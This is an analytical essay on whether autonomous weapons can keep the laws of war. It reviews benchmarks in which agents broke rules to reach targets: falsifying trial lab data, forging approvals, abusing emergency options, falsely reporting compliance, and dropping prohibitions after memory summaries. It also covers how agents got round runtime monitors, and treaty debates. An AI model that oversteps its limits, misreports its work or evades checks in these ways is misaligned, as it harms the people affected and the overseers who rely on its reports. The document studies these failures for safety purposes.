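Most tests of rule-keeping over many steps use office work. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) built 40 scenarios in which an agent had a performance target and legal, ethical or safety rules. They posted the benchmark in December 2025, and a later revision covers 12 models from 2025 and the first half of 2026. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify, and described this as correcting data errors.

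Other language models judged each run, counting only intentional violations. The violation rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most of the models had a rate of at least 25%. Grok 4.20 still broke the rules in 56.4% of runs when the instructions presented the target as desirable but did not order the model to reach it.

Li and colleagues then asked each model to judge its own runs. In 247 of the 298 runs with violations (83%), the model rated its own violation as unethical. A model can therefore recognize a violation when asked and still commit one while pursuing a goal, so an exam on the Geneva Conventions would be a poor safety test for a planner.

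Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 40 scenarios, which shows that good behaviour is achievable on these tasks, but a true failure rate of up to about 9% on such scenarios could still produce that result. From older to newer models, violation rates fell in five of nine product families and rose in four. The two clearest changes were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. An army that updates the model inside a planning tool would therefore need to test the tool again from the beginning.

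### Pressure to finish the task

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a user hands over a task and leaves. They created seven fictional organisations with staff lists, internal documents and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. The user had no authority to waive the rule and there was nobody to ask, so the agent could comply only by leaving the task unfinished and reporting that.

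Each scenario had a version with the rule in an internal document and a version in which the user stated it in the instructions. The agents worked on both versions with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the user told the agent not to stop until the task was fully done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These messages stated that they were automatic and did not come from the user. Twelve open models (models that anyone can download) completed 13,968 runs, including control runs without any rule. The average violation rates were:

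| Where the agent found the rule | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Pressure increased violations in both cases, but where the rule appeared made a much bigger difference. Under pressure, 98.3% of the document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The most common justification was that the user wanted the task finished.

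Models in the benchmark most often broke a rule by using an emergency option when its conditions were not met. This is cruder than norm avoidance, in which an agent makes an exception apply. An agent could abuse the exceptions in the law of war in this cruder way too, for instance by treating a medical unit as having ignored a warning that nobody gave. One model did something similar when it recorded an approval that a finance director had never given.

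In a third of the 178 violations under pressure that the researchers examined, the agent falsely stated in its final report that it had complied. Commanders therefore could not rely on an agent's own account of whom it had spared, and would need logs that the agent cannot write to.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. The benchmark includes no closed models, and the pressure came from prompts and automatic messages rather than from training. Training can also make agents persistent, and Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which agents trained this way turned to out-of-bounds methods when they could not solve their tasks.

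### Rules lost when an agent's memory is summarised

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. If the summary omits a rule that is not written down anywhere else, the agent continues without it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild existing software under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the models were told to include constraints that should persist. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

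Models' summaries are especially likely to drop prohibitions. In 44 real programming sessions, the summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. In the convoy example, such a summary would keep the order to stop the column but might lose the order to spare the wounded.

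Several experiments show that losing a rule leads to violations:

- Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing people outside a company. No model broke a rule while the full text was in view. After one summary, the violation rate was 30%. For one model, Chen also edited the summary by hand. Without the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time, and with the rule restored, it never did.
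- *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports violations in 87% of runs when a summary omitted the limits on what the agent was authorised to do, and in none when the summary kept them.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before its memory was summarised. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions.

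Agents also break some rules that are still in their context. In the software-building tasks, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction immediately after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in the text it works from. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that one model's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth. Over the same period, the model always followed an instruction to include a reference number. Tests of formatting rules are weak evidence about compliance with the laws of war, and one of the four models examined in this detail showed almost no decline. If the pattern does extend to serious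 rules, an agent could keep sending its commander punctual, correctly formatted reports after it had stopped obeying its prohibitions.

One remedy is to keep the rules out of the summary and add them back word for word after each summary. This reduced violations to zero in Chen's main tests. Wang and colleagues wrote a separate program to find and store users' constraints. It preserved more than 90% of them, compared with 17% for ordinary summaries.

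A weapon's planner would need to preserve facts as well as rules. If a summary includes only "six soldiers near the second truck", the planner loses the fact that one of them surrendered an hour ago, and the ban on attacking people who have surrendered won't protect that soldier. Each person's status should therefore be kept in a separate store that no summary can rewrite, as in the status automaton used for shielding.

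### How far office tasks tell us about armed conflict

In both the office tests and the convoy, an agent has an order it cannot fully carry out within the rules, the person who gave the order cannot lift those rules, and the agent can obey them by stopping. Military rules also tend to be in manuals and standing orders, while the mission comes from the commander. Agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke the most rules under that arrangement. Repeating the ban in the commander's order would probably help, but agents still broke 8.5% of the rules that users had stated directly.

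The percentages do not show how often agents would break rules in war. The scenarios force a conflict between the goal and the rule every time, so their violation rates don't measure how often such conflicts would arise. Behaviour also varies so much between nearly identical office tasks that nobody can predict a rate for airstrikes from a rate for payments. Li and colleagues had models check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and report the result. The models cheated in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal and in 4.5% when it was for a research grant.

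Agents may keep the rules of war better than they keep arbitrary company rules. Chen found that summarising raised violations of arbitrary company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of serious safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models learn such norms in training, so they depend less on the text in front of them. The rule against killing the wounded is surely closer to these norms than to a company's email policy.

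But a military planner has to help with lawful killing, so a general reluctance to do harm is not enough to protect the wounded and surrendering. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18.4% of the scenarios, and a military customer would want a model that refuses far fewer. The model would still have to make a fine distinction between a soldier who may be attacked and the same soldier a few seconds later with his hands up. Chen's tasks do not show whether a model would treat that distinction as a serious norm or as one more local rule.

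The office tests are better evidence against the argument that a planner is safe because it has read the law, can state it correctly and recognises violations. Agents in these tests broke rules they had read or written down, and some condemned the violation afterwards. A developer who claims that a military planner behaves differently needs evidence from long simulated missions that include people who surrender, are wounded or come to help.

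### Enforcing rules outside the model

If rules written in a prompt are unreliable, engineers can add a rule-based override. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) does this for a robot arm. The program stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the planned route before the arm moves, so the constraint does not weaken as the conversation grows.

Kekatos and colleagues apply the idea to military staff work, with the protection of medical transport as their main example. An agent organises a medical evacuation in four steps: it obtains the protective emblem for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each step looks lawful by itself, but the free text of the cargo list mentions ammunition, so the flight would misuse the emblem.

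Their system tests each proposed action on a copy of its model of the situation. One monitor checks where people, aircraft and records are or could go, another checks the order and timing of events, and a third checks what the text means. The system carries out the action only if the combined result is acceptable. In the example, it blocks the crossing because it has a record that the aircraft carries the emblem, finds ammunition mentioned in the text and detects that the aircraft is about to leave friendly territory. It also reports the rule and evidence behind the refusal.

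The system was tested in simulations of medical evacuation and military supply, each with nine sequences of actions that led to a violation and nine that did not. With all three monitors, the system blocked every harmful sequence and refused no lawful action. Without monitors, every harmful sequence succeeded, and with only one or two, a substantial share did. In a further experiment, a planner that had not been given the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the system and in none with it. After a refusal, the planner found a compliant way to finish the mission about four times in five.

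These results are encouraging, but the text monitor looks only for words on a fixed list, so it could miss an unusual term for ammunition. The system also protects only against actions that pass through it. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could move records without triggering the location check, and in another test a forged authorisation satisfied a rule. Both gaps matter more with an agent that keeps trying after it is blocked. In *Unfinished-Bench*, an agent tried to sign an approval in someone else's name, and when the tool rejected the signature, it released the orders through an emergency option.

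The evacuation example is also easier than the convoy for a planner that proposes strikes. The system can read a cargo list directly, but it has to rely on a detector, which can be wrong, to identify a surrendering soldier. The system's rules also concern only the past or the present, so they can stop an ambulance aircraft from carrying ammunition but cannot yet express a duty such as sending the aircraft to get a casualty to surgery.

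## Whether the law lets a machine make these judgements

Harm budgets, shields, overrides and monitors all rely on a machine to determine whether a protective rule applies. The ICRC argues that the law leaves very little room for this when the target is a person, and it wants a treaty ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. If the ICRC is right, much of the engineering described so far would improve weapons that armies should not use at all.

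### From human duties to a ban

The ICRC's position paper reaches the ban in six steps:

1. Legal duties bind humans. Parties to a conflict act through people, and Article 57 of Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose whom it strikes. At activation, the user therefore has to judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period.
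3. That is possible only if whatever may trigger the weapon will probably keep the same legal status until the strike.
4. People's status can change within seconds, and in more ways than a target profile can list.
5. In almost any realistic combat, using such weapons against people therefore carries a significant risk of violations.
6. States should ban them by treaty.

Few governments dispute that humans bear the legal duties. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that meets in Geneva, provides that international humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. But governments disagree about what this requires. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 meeting, Russia considers human control important but wants each state to choose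 what form it takes. Türkiye held, according to a United Nations transcript from the experts' final day, that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control.

The ICRC's own wording is partly compatible with these states' position. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, as long as a human assesses whether they do so well enough for the attack to be lawful. A commander who has studied the test results and concludes that a detector can recognise surrender on this road, in this weather, has made that assessment. The premise therefore excludes a commander who never asks whether the machine is good enough, but not one who has good reasons to rely on it.

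Taken literally, the duty to judge every possible strike would rule out all weapons, because even a rifle bullet can hit a man who has just raised his hands. The ICRC limits the duty to changes that are reasonably foreseeable. Wood's example of a drone that mistakes mops for rifles suggests a looser standard, under which users have judged enough if they know the weapon's error rate and compare it with the alternatives. That rate doesn't establish the status of any particular person, however. Artillery crews also fire without knowing the status of everyone they might hit, but they choose the place and fire only moments before the shells land. Autonomous weapons differ from artillery in degree, and the difference grows with the length of the mission and the size of the area. This supports limiting missions to short periods and small areas more directly than it supports a ban.

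The premise is strongest for a series of strikes. A commander who sends a weapon to strike the same road repeatedly can foresee that the first strike will leave wounded people there, even if nobody can predict which soldiers they will be.

The claim about changing status is harder to assess. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target if he wants to help the enemy, because he is then taking a direct part in hostilities, but he remains protected if he is stealing for personal gain. No camera can detect the difference, and a human sentry may not be able to either. When there is doubt, the law presumes that he is a civilian, and designers could make a machine hold fire.

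A weapon might also keep up with changes of status by checking again just before it fires. The commander would then need to foresee only that the weapon will detect a surrender, not who will surrender. Wood's point that surrender consists of outward acts supports this argument. The ICRC doubts that a target profile can cover the many signs of surrender. Human soldiers face the same variety, however, so the argument depends on how well machines perform, and the burden of proof is on those who want to field them. The surrenders to machines in Ukraine do not meet that burden, because humans were operating the machines.

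The last step goes beyond existing law, and the ICRC presents it that way. It argues that states have often banned weapons that had some lawful uses. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines left anti-vehicle mines legal, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police forces could adopt anti-personnel autonomous weapons and armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

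The United States disagrees. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, summarised in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), it argues that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Wood's example supports a similar point, since an attacker forbidden to use the drone might drop the bomb instead. But this is a reason against a ban only if the bomb would be lawful and the attacker has no better option, such as a drone with a human pilot.

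A ban could deprive armies of a weapon that would have killed fewer people than the alternative. Without a ban, armies may field weapons that recognise protected people poorly, and there may be no evidence of the mistake afterwards. Most armed forces do not yet depend on autonomous weapons against people, so they would give up less under a ban now than under a later one. The ICRC's six steps are a strong argument against a weapon that stays over the same people for hours and strikes repeatedly, though they don't prove that every autonomous weapon used against people is unlawful.

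### When a machine kills everyone it lawfully may

In an essay of November 2025, the international lawyer Yuval Shany argued that even strict compliance with IHL by autonomous weapons could undermine the law's humanitarian spirit. IHL permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and soldiers sometimes hold back. Even if engineers solved the recognition problem and built a machine that never attacked a protected person, a machine built to attack whenever the law allowed would remove that restraint.

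In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who jumped out of a trench and ran along the top, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He held his fire partly because the man no longer looked to him like a fascist but like a fellow creature. Under today's Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the runner would still be a lawful target. He was not wounded and had not surrendered, and Orwell thought he was probably carrying a message to an officer, so a machine that applied the article perfectly could shoot him.

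An invented example shows how much this might matter. Of 100 people who come into view, 80 are lawful targets and 20 are protected:

| | Lawful targets killed | Protected people killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 72 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 75 |
| Perfectly compliant machine | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |

The machine has a perfect legal record, yet five more people are dead.

A defender of the machine can reply that the three protected people had a right not to be attacked, whereas the eight men the soldiers spared were lucky. Soldiers who pity one man may take revenge on the next, and a machine does not get angry. A commander could also write mercy into the orders, for example by forbidding strikes on unarmed men who are running away. The machine would then spare every such man it recognised, while human soldiers would spare only some.

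That last reply is good, but it works only for situations someone has thought of, and nobody would have written a rule about trousers. Orders of this kind also give up military advantage, so an army under pressure has a reason to withdraw them.

Shany's argument shows that counting violations is an incomplete measure of what a weapon does to people, though it does not show that a compliant machine would break the law. The argument also bears on how designers choose the reward. An agent that earns points for each enemy soldier killed has a reason to shoot the running man, but one that earns points only for stopping a column has no reason to unless he could get the trucks moving again.

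### Limiting the mission

An army can also protect people without relying on a machine to recognise them. It can restrict the weapon's targets, area, operating time and number of strikes, which makes the weapon less likely to encounter protected people. The ICRC wants a treaty to require such limits for every autonomous weapon that the treaty does not ban. The treaty would allow only targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and only where no civilians are present. It would also require human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off, as far as feasible. A weapon that nobody can switch off would have to destroy or disable itself.

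Tanks and radars are far more likely to remain lawful targets than objects that become military through their use. A bus carrying troops to the front is a military objective for that journey and a civilian object afterwards. If a commander activates a weapon against it in the morning, the bus may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

In a planning problem, these limits are conditions on the action "strike". The system may strike only if

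$$x \in M,\qquad g \in G,\qquad t \le \tau,\qquad n < K$$

Here *x* is the type of target and *M* the list of permitted types; *g* is the location and *G* the permitted area; *t* is the time since activation and τ the time limit; and *n* is the number of strikes already made and *K* the maximum. Checking the target type still requires a detector, and checking the location requires reliable navigation. Checking the time and the number of strikes requires only a clock and a counter, which work without recognising anyone, and the agent cannot get around them by pointing its sensors elsewhere.

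The limits also make the user's task more manageable. If the system over the convoy makes one of its five engagement decisions every minute, there are 3,125 possible sequences of decisions in five minutes and 5¹²⁰, an 84-digit number, in two hours. Most of these sequences are not worth considering, and other people's actions multiply the possibilities in both cases. Even so, a commander or tester can work through the main things that could happen in five minutes.

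Less time also gives fewer people a chance to arrive. Suppose that rescuers come at random after a strike, on average one every half hour. The chance that at least one has come within *t* hours is

$$1-e^{-2t}$$

which is 98% after two hours and 15% after five minutes.

A time limit doesn't protect soldiers wounded by the first strike, because they are on the road as soon as it lands. The number of strikes allowed matters more for them. If *K* is 1, the agent gains nothing by preparing a second strike. In the convoy example, this rules out both the plan worth 9, which strikes the rescuers, and the plan worth 8.5, which keeps the camera off the road. Waiting, worth 7, may also need more than one strike. If it does, the best remaining plan is to strike once and hold fire, worth 4. An army could get around the limit by sending twenty single-strike drones in turn, so the count has to cover the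 whole operation.

The limits do not fully protect soldiers who are out of the fight. The treaty wording the ICRC proposed in August 2026 would ban weapons triggered by people, or whose target profile represents people. A weapon that targets only tanks would remain lawful. Suppose it finds a tank whose crew are standing on the hull with their hands up. The tank still fits the profile, and keeping the weapon away from civilians does not protect the crew, because they are soldiers. The same is true of the wounded men and the army medic beside a military truck. Limits on targets therefore reduce, but do not remove, the need to recognise protected people, unless a human looks before each further strike.

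The limits would hamper armies most in the situations where they most want autonomy. If an activation may last only five minutes, a two-hour patrol needs 24 human assessments, each requiring either someone nearby or a working link to the weapon, which jamming can cut. A force also could not use these weapons against advancing infantry, and would have to rely on its own soldiers, artillery or drones with human pilots. The limits would change little for defensive systems that shoot down missiles, because armed forces mostly use them this way already.

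### Reviewing a weapon that has learned

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use. The ICRC concludes that to tell whether an autonomous weapon's use would be lawful, they must be able to understand, predict and explain how it works.

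A review is simplest when the weapon has stopped learning, because the reviewers then test the same system that the army will use. The ICRC holds that if the makers retrain the weapon between missions, the state must review it again whenever a change affects how it selects or engages targets. This could mean frequent reviews, since the office tests of language models showed that a newer version is not necessarily safer.

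Learning during a mission is the most serious problem, because the weapon may act in ways that no reviewer has tested. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. But a weapon that learned before the mission to keep its camera off the road doesn't change these parameters. It stays within its area, time limit and list of targets while avoiding the evidence that would stop it from firing.

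Neither the Protocol nor the draft specifies what evidence is enough. The weaknesses of each method suggest what a reviewer could ask for:

| Method | Documents to request | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | The definition of harm, the budget for each kind of harm, and the final penalty per violation | Missions in a simulator that the developer did not build, with and without a much more valuable target |
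| Shielding | The formulas, the legal reading behind each change of status, the events missing from the model, and the data behind each probability | Situations that the model leaves out, such as a new way of surrendering, and situations in which the shield blocks every action |
| Rule-based override | The complete rules, the list of people who can switch them off, and the logs | The same missions with agents trained with and without the check, comparing how often each looks at the people near a target |

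If violations clearly rise when the target becomes more valuable, the agent is trading protection for military gain. If the agent trained with the check looks less often at the people near a target, it may have learned not to find out who they are.

The amount of testing required is a problem for every method. To be 95% confident that a system commits a violation in fewer than one mission in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent missions with no violations. At two hours each, that is almost seven years of continuous flying. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulators, and field trials have to show that the simulators are realistic. After a major change to target selection, testers largely have to start the count again, because the old missions are no longer good evidence about the new system.

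Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result. The article binds only parties to the Protocol. Türkiye, which is not a party, told the other experts that states should conduct reviews according to their own obligations. The United States is not a party either, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The ICRC considers reviews essential but not a substitute for agreed international limits, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

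### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed these limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention deals with different weapons in separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

The experts' task from 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", in the words of the United Nations (2025). They adopted these elements on 4 September 2026. The parties then had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, whether to start negotiating a treaty. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a binding ban, and the United States was among those that opposed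 such a mandate. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the outcome took something from several proposals:

| Proposal | Text to be written | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
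| Adopted decision | Document whose legal nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The experts will now draft the document itself, starting in March 2027, and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The new task is some progress, since the experts previously had to produce only the elements of a text. But they still work by consensus, and Russia and the United States both reject new binding limits. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, backed a call for negotiations by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

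The December 2025 draft of the elements has no specific rule for people hors de combat. It bans attacks on the civilian population, individual civilians and civilian objects, but does not mention soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Only the general requirement to comply with IHL covers them. A designer who used the draft as a specification would find a rule protecting the villager on the convoy's road, but no specific rule for the wounded men he came to help. The draft also includes the limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, but only as measures that states "should" take.

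The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 names wounded, sick and surrendering combatants among the people at risk from anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It also objects that the July version of the text dropped an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature. In September, the experts adopted a version without the ban the ICRC wanted. Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Less than two weeks after the Review Conference, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called for states to revisit the ban.

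The adopted definition could also cause disputes about weapons like the one over the convoy. It excludes attacks in which the people in charge decide the specific targets and the timing. Before it was adopted, the experts' chair put on record that a "specific group of targets" could be a particular formation they had identified. A commander who chose the column himself might therefore argue that the definition does not cover his weapon. The better reading is that it does, because the system decides when to strike. But his argument would be more plausible if he also set a narrow time window.

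### US policy

The main US rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that can vary with the weapon and its use. It also requires systems to complete their engagements within the time and area their users intended. A system that cannot do so must stop or get input from an operator. These limits on the mission are similar to the ICRC's, but the US military decides how strict to make them.

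Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that target objects rather than people are exempt, but only if operators supervise them. A weapon that targets people therefore needs approval, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive requires users to follow the law of war but sets no separate technical standard for recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers.
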